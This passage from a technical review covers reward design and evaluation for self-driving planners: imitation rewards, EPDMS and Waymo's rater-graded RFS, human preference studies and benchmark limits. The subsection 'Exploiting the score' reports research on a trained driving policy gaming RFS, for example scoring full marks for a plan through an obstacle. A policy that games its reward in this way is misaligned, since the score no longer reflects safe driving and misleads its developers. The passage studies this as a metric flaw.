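As in Waymo's study, the other traffic didn't react to the policy's driving. Gao and colleagues also measure the car's distance to the nearest point on the human's path, so the reward doesn't penalise waiting longer behind the van, but it could penalise passing the van at a much greater distance than the human did.

### Rewarding closeness to the human

*CarPlanner* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) makes closeness to the human driver the main reward, whereas RAD's reward has no effect until the car strays past a limit. *CarPlanner* builds a trajectory one position at a time. The reward for each position is the negative of its distance from where the human was at that moment, with 1 point subtracted for a collision and 1 for being outside the drivable area.

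Unlike a loss on recordings, which covers only the situations the human met, this reward also applies in situations the planner reaches through its own earlier choices. If the trajectory has drifted half a metre from the human's path, moving back earns more reward. The reward also compares timing, so a planner that waits three seconds longer than the human loses reward until it catches up, even if the wait was sensible. During training, the planner receives the route and range of speeds the human chose, so that it doesn't average different manoeuvres. On the road, it generates a trajectory for each combination of route and speed range, and a selector picks one using rules for safety, comfort and progress.

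A test on nuPlan with replayed traffic compared planners trained with different parts of the reward. With only the collision and road penalties, the planner learned to stay still and scored 31.79. It scored 90.44 with only the distance reward, which is based on human driving, and 94.07 with both. The distance reward taught the planner to move, and adding the penalties corrected some of its mistakes.

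An imitation-trained version of the same planner scored 93.41, only 0.66 points below the version trained with reinforcement learning. The small gap isn't surprising, because most of the reward measures closeness to the human. The discount factor was also 0.1, so a reward two steps ahead counted for 1 per cent and training came close to grading each position separately.

One result suggests that the two versions learned differently. Hiding the car's past motion, a common defence against the copycat problem, raised the imitation version's score from 91.51 to 92.72 but lowered the reward-trained version's from 94.07 to 89.51. Zhang, Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning already avoids the problem. They also found that hiding the motion made it harder to estimate future rewards, which alone could explain the drop. They acknowledge that relying on an expert may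 prevent the planner from finding anything better.

### A small amount of human driving

If imitation is used mainly to teach driving manners, it may not need much data. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a policy by self-play with a sparse reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They first trained a separate policy to imitate a small set of recordings of human driving, then froze it. During self-play, they penalised the new policy more the further its action probabilities moved from those of the frozen one.

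BC-SAC compares the policy with human drivers only in recorded situations, but this penalty applies in every situation the policy reaches. The frozen policy may choose poor actions in situations that the drivers it learned from never encountered, and the reward has to outweigh the penalty there.

With no human data, the policy caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of test scenes with replayed human traffic. Adding 30 minutes of recordings reduced this to 0.7 per cent, and 3 or 30 hours gave about the same result. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6 per cent. In one example, the policy without human data drove through a narrow gap, while the policy with human data waited for traffic to pass.

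The human data made the policy more compatible with other traffic but improved its overall reliability much less. Adding 30 minutes of recordings also raised the rate of leaving the road from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent, so the share of drives that reached the goal without either kind of failure stayed at about 97 per cent. The simulator's maps, starting positions and goals also came from Waymo's recordings, so the 30 minutes were not the only human input.

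### When the two signals conflict

The plan closest to the human's trajectory is often not the one that scores highest under the rules. If the human passed the van slowly, a faster pass earns more for progress but less for matching the human. *HAD* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the two signals as rewards for the same planner, which generates candidate trajectories and learns to score them. The paper used PDMS as the rule-based reward and tested the planner on its extension, EPDMS. The table also shows three of EPDMS's component scores.

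| Reward | EPDMS | Avoiding collisions | Comfort | Consistency between successive plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the human trajectory | 62.6 | 92.0 | 41.3 | 3.9 |
| PDMS | 87.8 | 97.9 | 98.2 | 84.5 |
| Both | 86.9 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 80.8 |
| Each rule as a separate reward | 88.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 86.2 |

When the rule-based reward (PDMS) was combined with closeness to the logged trajectory, the EPDMS score fell by 0.9 points. This is weak evidence against imitation, because PDMS and EPDMS share their main components, including collisions, the drivable area, progress and comfort. Training on PDMS alone therefore optimises the planner for nearly the same measure as the test, and EPDMS does not measure similarity to human driving. Ranking the planners by distance from the logged trajectory might well reverse the order.

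The human drivers scored 90.3, so a perfect copy of their trajectories would have beaten every planner in the table. The low score of 62.6 therefore doesn't show that human trajectories are bad either. The closeness reward evidently failed to produce good copies, and part of the reason may be that distance is a poor measure of smoothness. For example, a trajectory could have a point every half second, alternately 10 cm left and right of the human's path. Its average error would be only 10 cm, but the car would accelerate from side to side at about 1.6 m/s².

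Closeness worked much better as a supervised target. When the planner learned to predict how close each candidate was to the human's trajectory, without any rule-based scores or reinforcement learning, it reached 86.7. The finished planner kept that target, with ten times the weight of the reinforcement learning loss. Finding out which reward produces the better driver would require testing all the versions in closed loop, using a measure that none of them had trained on. Yao and colleagues ran a closed-loop test in the simulator HUGSIM, but only of the finished design.

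### Training the two signals in parallel

*Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the conflicting objectives of imitation and reward can leave a shared network stuck. Its system, PaIR-Drive, trains a separate branch for each objective. The imitation branch learns to reproduce the human trajectory. The reward branch starts from the human trajectory and proposes a group of changes, such as moving left or slowing down. A simulator scores the results, and training favours the changes that score above the group's average. On the road there is no human trajectory, so the reward branch starts from the imitation branch's plan, and a learned scorer picks the final trajectory.

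Engineers can therefore replace the imitation branch without retraining the other branch. The imitation planner used as the starting point scored 84.0 PDMS on NAVSIM. Starting from that planner, PaIR-Drive reached 89.7, while the usual approach of imitation followed by reinforcement learning reached 87.9.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parallel training, because PaIR-Drive also has the learned scorer. With a different imitation planner, adding only the scorer raised PDMS by 2.1 points, more than the 1.8-point gap between the parallel and sequential versions. On EPDMS, the scorer alone raised that planner from 84.3 to 87.0. The full system reached 87.9, or 89.6 when it could choose the best of six plans. The scorer could therefore account for half to three-quarters of the EPDMS gain. The consistency of successive plans fell from 87.6 to 74.0.

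Lian and colleagues also used PaIR-Drive to revise the human trajectories. On scenes where the humans had scored below 80, the average EPDMS rose from 50.0 to 60.8. Some revisions were clearly worthwhile, since one recorded driver had turned left against a traffic light. But the largest gain was in lane keeping, from 46.2 to 66.5, and the annotator in *DriveCritic* usually preferred the human who had left the lane centre. Some of the lane-keeping revisions may therefore have made the driving worse.

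### Choosing the weight

The weight λ has no natural scale. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, λ has to rise tenfold to keep the same balance, so a value from one system means little in another. Grislain and colleagues gave imitation a weight of 1 and reward a weight of 0.05, and this still improved safety over imitation alone when the human could see more than the policy. The Waymo researchers searched over a grid of settings and chose eight reinforcement learning updates for every imitation update.

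A policy trained with too little imitation drives strangely. Waymo's reward-only policy swerved and accelerated abruptly, and in one scene it slowed down in a junction and a replayed car hit it from behind. Relying too much on imitation leaves a policy insensitive to small but serious errors. In one scene, MGAIL hit a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, while BC-SAC left enough room.

Imitation also keeps training stable when the policy can't try out its own actions. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL* (Noguchi and Yamamoto, 2025) trains a policy on a fixed set of simulated drives. A network that estimates future reward can greatly overrate actions missing from such a set, and the policy then learns to choose them. An imitation term counters this by pulling the policy towards human driving. Some of the simulated drives ended in crashes, so at each position the policy imitates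 a blend of the two nearest human trajectories instead. This policy collided less and completed more of its routes than policies trained by imitation alone.

Changing the weight doesn't always have the intended effect. In a racing experiment in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026), raising the weight on safety from 0.1 to 10 slowed laps from 5.136 to 5.209 seconds but also increased safety violations. Taking separate safety steps between imitation steps gave safer driving than adding the two losses together.

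A single weight also applies equally to every kind of departure from human driving. *SimWAM* (2026) holds its policy close to a frozen imitation policy but gives forward position only a fifth of the weight of the other coordinates. The reward can therefore alter the time at which the car passes the van more easily than the path it takes.

A designer can also limit how far the policy may depart from the demonstrations, instead of penalising departures. *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (2026) compared the two approaches on several racing tracks. With a fixed penalty weight, both speed and resemblance to the demonstrations varied from track to track, so each track seemed to need its own tuning. The policy trained with a limit stayed fast and met the limit on every track without retuning.

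## Asking people which driving is better

Engineers also use human judgement as a training signal, especially for qualities such as courtesy that are hard to write as rules. A person watching a scene can often tell whether a slow driver was careful or merely hesitant. Recordings and rule-based scores don't show this difference, and they can disagree about the same scene.

### Grades, choices and takeovers

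A rater can grade a trajectory, for example from 0 to 10, or watch two trajectories through the same scene and choose the better one. A safety driver can also sit in the car and take over when its driving becomes unacceptable.

Grades show whether each plan is acceptable as well as which plan is better. But people use scales differently, and one rater's 7 may be another's 9. Asking people to choose between two plans avoids this problem. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes such choices as easy for people to make, whereas demonstrations can be costly to collect. However, a choice doesn't show whether the preferred plan is acceptable, since both plans may be bad.

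A takeover is harder to interpret. Suppose the policy pulls out from behind the van too early, and the safety driver brakes and steers back. Something was wrong, but the takeover doesn't show which decision caused it. The model driver in UN Regulation 157 needs 1.15 seconds to recognise a danger and begin braking, and a policy that makes ten decisions a second makes 11 or 12 in that time. The safety driver's steering is a useful example of how to get out of the opposite lane, but it doesn't show whether the car should have waited, edged out for a better view or gone two seconds sooner. Because the driver took over, nobody finds out whether the policy would have braked by itself.

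Spencer and colleagues turn takeovers into constraints on the policy's estimate of how well a drive will go. While the person leaves the policy alone, the estimate for its actions should stay above a threshold that means "good enough". At the moment of a takeover, it should be below the threshold. While the person is driving, the policy treats their actions as close to the best available. It therefore learns to stay in situations where nobody would intervene. Spencer and colleagues accept this lower standard than driving as well as possible because learning the best action in every situation would mean asking the expert about every situation.

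### Turning choices into a reward

To train on choices, an engineer can assume that every trajectory has a hidden score R and that people usually, but not always, choose the trajectory with the higher score. The standard formula for the probability that a person chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R(A) − R(B)))).

The constant β sets how reliably people pick the better option. With β at 1, people pick the better trajectory 73 per cent of the time when it is one point ahead, and 88 per cent of the time when it is two points ahead. Equal scores give an even split. Myers and colleagues use the same formula for single actions, such as slowing down or moving left, and replace R with the expected return after each action.

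People's choices can train a network to score trajectories. Training reduces the sum of −ln P(chosen over rejected) across all recorded choices. The trained network can then score trajectories that nobody has compared, and a policy can train on those scores as its reward.

In *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021), 10 of 14 people preferred the second video in one pair. With β set to 1, the formula therefore scores the second video higher than the first by ln(10/4), or 0.92. If the first video had beaten a third by the same margin, the second would score 1.83 higher than the third. The formula then predicts that 86 per cent of people would choose the second over the third, even if nobody had compared those two.

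Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions. The learned reward therefore can't show whether a trip is worth its risk unless some of the comparisons include a parked car. Knox and colleagues' comparison between a parked car and one that crashes halfway would be useful to include.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations instead of choices. It assumes that the demonstrator was driving about as well as possible by some unknown reward, and searches for a reward that fits. Helou and colleagues give the common form as a weighted sum,

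R = Σ w(j) φ(j),

where the designer chooses the features φ, such as the distance to other cars, and the algorithm finds the weights w. For example, if drivers regularly wait four seconds behind the van to avoid crossing in front of an oncoming car, clearance must have a high weight compared with time.

Unlike behaviour cloning, which produces only a policy, this method produces a reward that can also apply in new situations. However, many rewards fit the same driving. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration because it makes all drives equally good. The algorithm therefore needs another principle for choosing among the rewards that fit. Like behaviour cloning, the method picks up drivers' bad habits.

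Helou and colleagues recommend using both demonstrations and choices. Demonstrations are more realistic but hard to collect in dangerous scenes. Researchers can use simulated videos to show people several responses to the same danger, but viewers struggle to judge speed and comfort from a video.

### How Waymo grades trajectories

Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset is the main public source of graded driving. The company used it for a public contest in 2025 and described it in a paper that October. It has 4,021 rare scenes, such as an animal on the road or a cyclist losing control. Xu and colleagues used programs to search driving logs for unusual events, then had people remove the ordinary ones. In a check on 6.4 million miles of logs, about 0.03 per cent of the driving remained after both steps.

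The grading works as follows:

1. A labeller finds the critical moment, which is the earliest frame where the event is visible and the car has begun to respond.
2. A prediction model generates up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds. A program groups them by features such as speed and lane changes, and keeps a varied selection, usually fewer than 12.
3. Raters choose three of these. At least one must be appropriate driving, and the other two should show different behaviour, which may be worse.
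4. Raters grade each of the three from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and take off 2 points for a major fault (unsafe, illegal or too slow to react) and 1 point for a minor fault (unnecessary braking or inefficient driving). They can take off more if a trajectory has several faults at once.

This procedure still relies on weights that somebody chose. A plan whose only fault is a near miss keeps 8 points, the same as a plan that brakes for no reason and then drives too slowly. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest grade for a safe and feasible trajectory, so a plan with one safety fault would pass under the written deductions. Raters may be stricter in practice, and many of the lowest-ranked trajectories did score below 6.

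The raters can also move forward through the recording to see what other road users did next. This helps them spot collisions, but the policy has to choose a plan before those events happen. A plan that pulls out into a risky gap and happens to avoid a collision may look as good to the raters as one that never risked a collision.

A new policy's plan will rarely match any of the three graded trajectories exactly, so the Rater Feedback Score (RFS) gives credit for being close to one. It compares positions three and five seconds ahead. At each time, a rater's trajectory with grade s gives the plan

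s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0),

where m is the larger of Δlong/τlong and Δlat/τlat. Here Δlong and Δlat are the distances between the plan and the graded trajectory, lengthwise and sideways, and τlong and τlat are the tolerances. Within both tolerances, the plan gets the full grade. Beyond them, the score falls quickly, and a plan at twice the tolerance gets a tenth of the grade.

| Time ahead | Lengthwise tolerance | Sideways tolerance |
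|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 4.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 7.2 m | 1.8 m |

These tolerances apply when the graded trajectory starts at 11 m/s or more. They are half as large below 1.4 m/s, and between the two speeds they are multiplied by

0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / 9.6.

RFS takes the highest of the three results at each time, averages the two times, and raises any final score below 4 to 4.

Suppose the best trajectory has a grade of 10 and starts at 10 m/s. The multiplier is 0.948, so the lengthwise tolerances are 3.79 m at three seconds and 6.83 m at five. Suppose also that a plan is 5 m behind this trajectory at three seconds and 6 m behind at five, with no sideways error, and that the other two trajectories are too far away to affect the score. At three seconds, m is 5/3.79 = 1.32, so the plan scores 10 × 0.1^0.32 = 4.8. At five seconds, it is within tolerance and scores 10. The average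 is 7.4.

Any plan far from all three graded trajectories gets the floor score of 4. That includes a plan that turns right when all three turn left, and also a sensible response that the raters didn't choose. Three trajectories are better than one recording, but they can't cover every acceptable answer.

Xu and colleagues checked that RFS rises when they make a model better equipped for rare scenes. Training on such scenes, adding cameras and sampling several plans together raised it from 7.14 to 7.39. The score therefore moves in the expected direction, but a stronger test would ask raters to grade the models' own plans and compare those grades with RFS.

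### Training on the raters' score

RFS correlated only mildly with ADE across the 19 contest entries that Xu and colleagues compared, so the choice between them as a reward could matter. Three entries used versions of the language model Qwen2.5 and generated reasoning text before planning.

| Entry | Reward in reinforcement learning | Driving data | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | RFS | WOD-E2E and CoVLA | 7.986 |
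| HMVLM | None | WOD-E2E | 7.736 |
| AutoVLA | ADE | WOD-E2E, nuPlan and nuScenes | 7.556 |

Xu and colleagues attribute Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning mainly to its reward. This is plausible, since Poutine trained on the measure the contest used. But the gap of 0.43 points between Poutine and AutoVLA doesn't measure the effect of the reward, because the entries also used different data and reasoning methods, and HMVLM beat AutoVLA without any reinforcement learning.

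Scores have risen slowly since then. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) lists published results on the hidden test scenes. The paper's own system ranks first with 8.135, the next best scored 8.079, and Poutine is fifth. The top system leaves an existing NVIDIA driving model unchanged and adjusts how strongly the model's written reasoning affects its plan.

### Exploiting the score

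A policy trained on RFS can learn to raise its score without driving in a way the raters would prefer. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang et al., 2026) identifies two ways this can happen. RFS checks only two moments, so the path between them can be bad. It also counts only the best match, so the policy can specialise in whichever highly graded trajectory is easiest to copy.

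The box in the road shows how serious the first problem could be. The car travels at 10 m/s and reaches the box after two seconds. Suppose raters gave 10 to a trajectory that passes on the left, with offsets of 0.75, 1.5, 0.75, 0 and 0 m at one to five seconds. A plan that drives straight through the box at the same speed also scores 10, because it is 0.75 m from that trajectory at three seconds, inside the tolerance of 0.95 m, and matches it at five.

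RFS has no collision check that would catch this. Xu and colleagues left one out because it would need the obstacles' locations, and in rare scenes the obstacles may be something like a flock of birds. The resulting score can be reasonable for ranking ordinary plans but unsafe as a policy's only objective.

Lu and colleagues changed the training reward in two ways and kept standard RFS for testing. They checked the plan at every second from one to five. They also replaced the best match with a weighted sum over the graded trajectories,

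Σ w(p) y(p) d(p), with w(p) proportional to e^(τy(p)).

Here y is a trajectory's grade, d is the factor between 0 and 1 that RFS applies for distance, and the weights w add up to 1. With τ at 0.3 and grades of 10, 8 and 4, the weights are 58, 32 and 10 per cent. A plan that matches only the best trajectory scores 5.8, and one that matches only the second-best scores 2.6. Under standard RFS, they would score 10 and 8, so the new reward favours the best trajectory much more strongly.

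They trained on 338 graded scenes and tested on 100 others. The table shows the highest test score that each version reached during training.

| Training reward | Standard RFS on test scenes |
|---|---|
| Standard RFS | 7.990 |
| Checks every second | 7.965 |
| Weighted sum, τ = 1 | 8.147 |
| Both changes, τ = 1 | 8.130 |
| Both changes, τ = 0.3 | 8.211 |
| Checks every second, all trajectories weighted equally | 7.834 |

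The weighted sum improved the score, while the extra checks barely changed it. The extra checks may still have improved the plans, because standard RFS doesn't measure improvements at one, two or four seconds. A collision check on the finished plans would be more informative. The differences are also uncertain, since there were only 100 test scenes and Lu and colleagues used the same scenes to choose the best moment in each run.

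The weighted sum can bring back the problem of averaging good answers. Ignoring the third trajectory, suppose the other two both have a grade of 10 and pass an obstacle five seconds ahead, one 1.5 m to its left and the other 1.5 m to its right. At 10 m/s, the sideways tolerance is 1.7 m, so a plan that heads for the obstacle is within tolerance of both and scores the full 10. A plan that follows the left-hand trajectory exactly scores only 5.9. Standard RFS would at least score the two plans equally.

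A larger part of the improvement came from making the policy try different manoeuvres. The training method samples several plans for a scene and makes those that score above average more likely. If the plans are nearly identical, they get nearly the same score and the policy learns little. Lu and colleagues therefore sampled two plans for each of eight intentions, such as slowing down or changing lanes to the left. This raised the policy's score from 7.696 to 8.211. When they sampled all 16 plans from a single intention, the score peaked between 7.728 and 7.992, depending on how they chose the intention, and then fell.

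In one of those single-intention runs, the score on the training scenes kept rising while the score on the test scenes fell. Lu and colleagues call this the standard sign of reward hacking. It could also be overfitting, where the policy memorises the right answers for the 338 training scenes without exploiting a flaw in the formula.

The recorded human drivers' trajectories have an RFS of 8.13 on the graded scenes, and the best policies now score about the same. But the plan that goes through the box shows why a high RFS does not prove that a policy drives well.

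### How often people agree

Human judgement is less useful when it is inconsistent. Helou and colleagues, at the self-driving company Motional, ran one of the largest studies of how consistent it is. They showed 65 people pairs of simulated videos in which a car drove through the same scene in two ways, and asked which was more reasonable. Each participant had driven at least 20,000 miles in North America. They collected 40,560 votes on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 votes per pair.

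| Share of votes for the more popular video | Pairs | Percentage of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 11% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 9% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 19% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 16% |
| Over 90% | 763 | 45% |

People agreed almost completely on nearly half of the pairs and were close to evenly split on about a tenth. Helou and colleagues chose many scenes to force difficult trade-offs, so ordinary driving might produce more agreement. They used all the votes to score every video. The typical annotator agreed with the resulting rankings 84.1 per cent of the time.

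They also used the votes to test a rulebook of 14 rules, which experts had ranked without seeing the votes. The rulebook ranked neither video above the other in 118 pairs, but it matched the crowd's ranking in 78.9 per cent of the others. This is not far below the typical annotator's rate, so people's judgements seem to follow rules that experts can write down, at least in sunny simulated streets without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles.

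People with the same values can still disagree about which driving is better. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (Pohl, Frauendorfer et al., October 2026) reported a survey in which 21 people compared seven pairs of trajectories in simple overhead animations. All 21 rejected a trajectory that hit a car and another that drove along a walkway, and 20 rejected one that hit a pedestrian. They split 15 to 6 between getting closer to the destination and taking a simpler path.

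Yet 7 of the 20 people who answered another question chose a trajectory that hit a cyclist. Pohl and colleagues suspect the cyclist was hard to see in the animation. A network trained on those votes would treat hitting a cyclist as an ordinary difference in preference.

Limited information may also explain some of the disagreement in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), a study of emergency braking systems. Three people judged whether the systems had braked appropriately, and all three agreed in just over two-thirds of cases. The raters saw only moving boxes from above, without camera views or the surrounding traffic.

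Raters can agree more often if they are allowed to name several acceptable responses. In *CoLT-Drive*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) inserted rare obstacles into images of 29 driving scenes. For each of 1,768 images, three annotators independently listed every acceptable combination of a speed action, such as slowing or stopping, and a steering action, such as keeping the lane or nudging left. All three lists were identical for 78.5 per cent of the images. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.825, and values above 0.8 usually count as strong agreement.

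This suggests that much of the disagreement in other studies comes from forcing people to pick a single best answer from several acceptable ones. The annotators also shared a written guide and used broad categories, which makes agreement easier. "Nudge left", for example, doesn't specify how much room to leave, which may be what careful people disagree about most.

### What an average hides

Engineers usually combine the judgements into a single grade or winner, which removes random mistakes but also discards information. Suppose three passengers grade one plan 7, 7 and 7, and another 10, 10 and 1. Both plans average 7, although the second frightened one passenger. The preference formula also loses this kind of information, because it gives two trajectories equal scores after an even split, whether everybody found them equally good or half the people strongly preferred each one.

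Adding raters doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. If the display hides a cyclist, a thousand raters will miss the cyclist just as twenty would. A larger group of people watching videos may still not represent the passengers and other road users whom the driving affects.

An engineer can keep more of this information by storing every vote and asking raters for their reasons. If raters disagree about comfort, the engineer might add a setting that passengers can change. If they disagree about whether a cyclist was in danger, they need a clearer view of the scene, and it may be best to treat the plan as unsafe until someone has checked.

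### Whether a car should drive like its passenger

If people differ in taste, each car could copy its owner. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people would like this. Fifteen students drove a simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the simulated car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so the students would not recognise their own drives.

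On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. On each driving task, at least 80 per cent preferred the style that they *thought* was closest to theirs, but between 46 and 67 per cent were wrong about which style that was. When shown their own driving on one task, several complained about it, for example that it left too much room.

The study was small, most participants were under 25, and the simulator didn't move, so they could not feel hard braking. They clearly preferred a more defensive style than their own on only two of the four tasks, and on another they chose a slightly more aggressive one. Still, the result is a problem for methods that learn a passenger's taste from their driving, such as inverse reinforcement learning, because the reward that explains how people drive may not match how they want to be driven.

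*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), describes an attempt to give a car a chosen driving style. The team, which included researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, sorted occasions when drivers had taken over from the automated system into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative". These labels are more informative than a takeover alone because they show in which direction the car should change. The team used the labels to find similar scenes in its driving data and built a set of 4,489 recordings of aggressive human driving.

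The reward was the negative distance between the planned trajectory and the aggressive driver's. People's feedback therefore determined which recordings to copy, while the reward measured how close the plan was to a human's trajectory, as *CarPlanner*'s reward does.

To test the result, five professional annotators compared plans in 199 scenes without knowing which model had produced them. In 75 per cent of comparisons, they judged that the plan from the model trained by reinforcement learning fitted the aggressive style at least as well as the original model's. The figure was 65 per cent for a model trained on the same recordings by ordinary imitation. Both figures count ties as successes, and the team had picked scenes where the original model was far from the desired style. The test shows that training can change a car's style, but the annotators didn't judge whether passengers would enjoy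 the new one, and Basu and colleagues' results suggest that many would not.

A personal style is a legitimate answer when the person who chooses it bears most of the downsides. A passenger who likes gentle acceleration arrives a little later, and one who wants to wait for a bigger gap before passing the van mainly delays themselves, though also any queue behind. But a passenger who wants to squeeze past the van to save three seconds puts the delivery driver at risk. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the retrained car moves into the opposite lane to pass vulnerable road users whom the original model would have followed, so people outside the car bear part of the risk.

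Designers could therefore set the same limits on safety and legality for everyone and let passengers choose within them. With a rulebook, they could fix the top rules and let each passenger rank delay against comfort. A company wouldn't need to train a separate policy for each customer, since one network can take the reward weights as an input, as Gigaflow's does.

The car could learn those weights by asking people which driving they prefer. Myers and colleagues' system starts with several possible sets of preferences, which differ in things like speed, following distance and choice of lane, and updates their probabilities after each answer. Suppose a passenger is equally likely to be patient or hurried. A patient passenger scores waiting behind the van 2 points higher than going, and a hurried one scores it 1 point lower. With β at 1, the preference formula gives an 88 per cent chance that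 a patient passenger chooses to wait and a 27 per cent chance that a hurried one does. If the passenger chooses to wait, the probability that they are patient rises from 50 to 77 per cent.

The system asks the passenger a question only when the answer is likely to improve the drive by more than a set amount, to avoid pestering them. In a simulated motorway study, people preferred its questions and its driving to those of two simpler methods. On a real road, few passengers could answer carefully in the second or two before an oncoming car arrives, so the car would have to ask about such choices beforehand or after the ride.

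## Judging whether the finished policy drives well

A company deciding whether a finished policy is good enough to release and a researcher deciding which of two policies drives better both need a test, which has to define good driving just as a reward does. If the test deducts marks for leaving the lane centre, a policy that moves over to give a delivery van plenty of room will lose marks, however it was trained.

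### How EPDMS scores a plan

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, set out the current form of EPDMS, the rule-based score that NAVSIM uses. The policy plans four seconds of driving, a program simulates the plan, and nine checks each give a subscore between 0 and 1. Four of them multiply the total and the other five form a weighted average:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

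| Term | What it checks | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| NC | No collision that is the car's fault | 0, ½, 1 |
| DAC | The car stays on the drivable area | 0, 1 |
| DDC | The car follows the direction of the lane | 0, ½, 1 |
| TLC | The car obeys traffic lights | 0, 1 |
| EP | Progress along the route | 0 to 1 |
| TTC | Time to collision stays long enough | 0, 1 |
| LK | The car keeps near the lane centre | 0, 1 |
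| HC | The plan continues the car's recent motion smoothly | 0, 1 |
| EC | Successive plans agree in acceleration and jerk | 0, 1 |

A plan that runs a red light scores zero, however smooth it is. Among the five averaged terms, a high score on one can offset a low score on another, as in a weighted sum.

*DriveCritic* (Song et al.) reports that the benchmark scores progress by dividing the distance the car covers by the distance that PDM-Closed, a hand-written planner, covers in the same scene, and capping the result at 1. If PDM-Closed covers less than 5 m, the benchmark ignores the ratio. A car that waits behind the van therefore loses no points for progress if PDM-Closed also gets stuck there.

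Suppose the van stands partly on the pavement. A car can get past without entering the opposite lane, but it has to spend more than two seconds over half a metre from the lane centre. Its lane-keeping score is 0. If everything else is perfect, the plan scores

(5 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.875.

A second car hangs back and covers three-quarters of the reference distance. With everything else perfect, it scores

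(3.75 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.922.

EPDMS therefore ranks hanging back above passing. Failing the lane-keeping check takes 2/16 off the score, as much as losing two-fifths of the progress, so the order changes only if the car that hangs back covers less than 60 per cent of the reference distance. The weights are the same on every road, except that, according to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), the benchmark switches lane keeping off at junctions, where the marked centreline may be unreliable. If the van fills the lane and the passing car has to drive in the opposite one, its direction score can also drop to ½, which halves the total to 0.44, or to 0, which makes the total 0.

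Cao and colleagues added a filter for cases like this. As *DriveWLA* (2026) describes it, the program changes a subscore to 1 if the human driver scored zero on the same check in the same scene. The filter covers every term except EC. If the recorded driver also moved out to pass the van, the passing car now scores 1 and beats the car that stays behind it. If the recorded driver waited, the passing car stays at 0.875. The score for the same manoeuvre therefore depends on what one person did, which is the problem that rule-based scoring was supposed to avoid. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that the filter can hide real failures, since the human may have driven badly.

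### Which EPDMS, and how precise

Two EPDMS scores may not be comparable. *DriveFuture* (2026) separates results from before and after a correction to the human filter. Cao and colleagues warn that even a newer version of a common numerical library can change the score. They also discourage reporting EPDMS on NAVSIM's ordinary test scenes, because those scenes lack the second stage of the official test. Many papers do so anyway, including *ZTRS* in its comparison of training signals.

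The official score also varies by about 1 point when the same system is retrained, and by up to 2 points between stages of a single training run, according to *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026). *ZTRS* and the best imitation-based planner differ by 0.2 points on the harder scenes, which is well within that variation.

### Testing from slightly wrong positions

A closed-loop test shows whether a policy can recover from its own mistakes, but it needs a realistic simulator and has to run every step in order. Cao and colleagues' pseudo-simulation is a compromise:

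1. The policy plans four seconds from real camera images. A program carries out the plan among simulated vehicles that react to the car, and scores it.
2. The policy plans again from several nearby positions, using images that the researchers rendered in advance. The positions lie up to 2 m to either side of where the human driver ended up, and at 5 m intervals along the road.
3. The program averages the second-stage scores, giving most weight to the positions closest to where the first plan ended, and multiplies the average by the first-stage score.

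The weight for a position x is exp(−|x − x̂|² / 2σ²), where x̂ is the end of the first plan and σ² is 0.1. If distances are in metres, a position half a metre from x̂ counts about 40 times as much as one a metre away. A policy that drifts to the left is therefore tested mostly on how well it recovers from positions to the left.

One experiment separates the effect of a wrong position from the effect of artificial images. A camera planner trained on real images scored 62.3 on the real first-stage views, 61.0 on rendered versions of them, and 44.2 from the displaced positions. Rendering lowered the score by about 1 point and displacement lowered it by about 17 more, so the second drop is a fairly direct measurement of covariate shift.

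Cao and colleagues compared several open-loop measures with closed-loop scores in the nuPlan simulator for 83 planners. ADE had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. EPDMS correlated with it at 0.83 when run in one stage and 0.89 when run in two. The two-stage test needed about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for the closed-loop simulation.

This is good evidence that the two-stage test can stand in for nuPlan, but the comparison left out the terms for traffic lights, lane keeping and EC, which nuPlan couldn't score. It doesn't show whether the lane-keeping term, which decided the example with the van, predicts anything about closed-loop driving. The planners also ranged from ones that just hold the car's speed to the best available, and a score that can separate such different planners may not be able to separate two good ones. nuPlan's closed-loop score is also a set of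 written rules, and Cao and colleagues make no claim about real roads.

Their March 2026 leaderboard shows what the score favours. PDM-Closed uses the exact positions of everything in the scene, while the other planners below use sensor data. The subscores are from the first stage.

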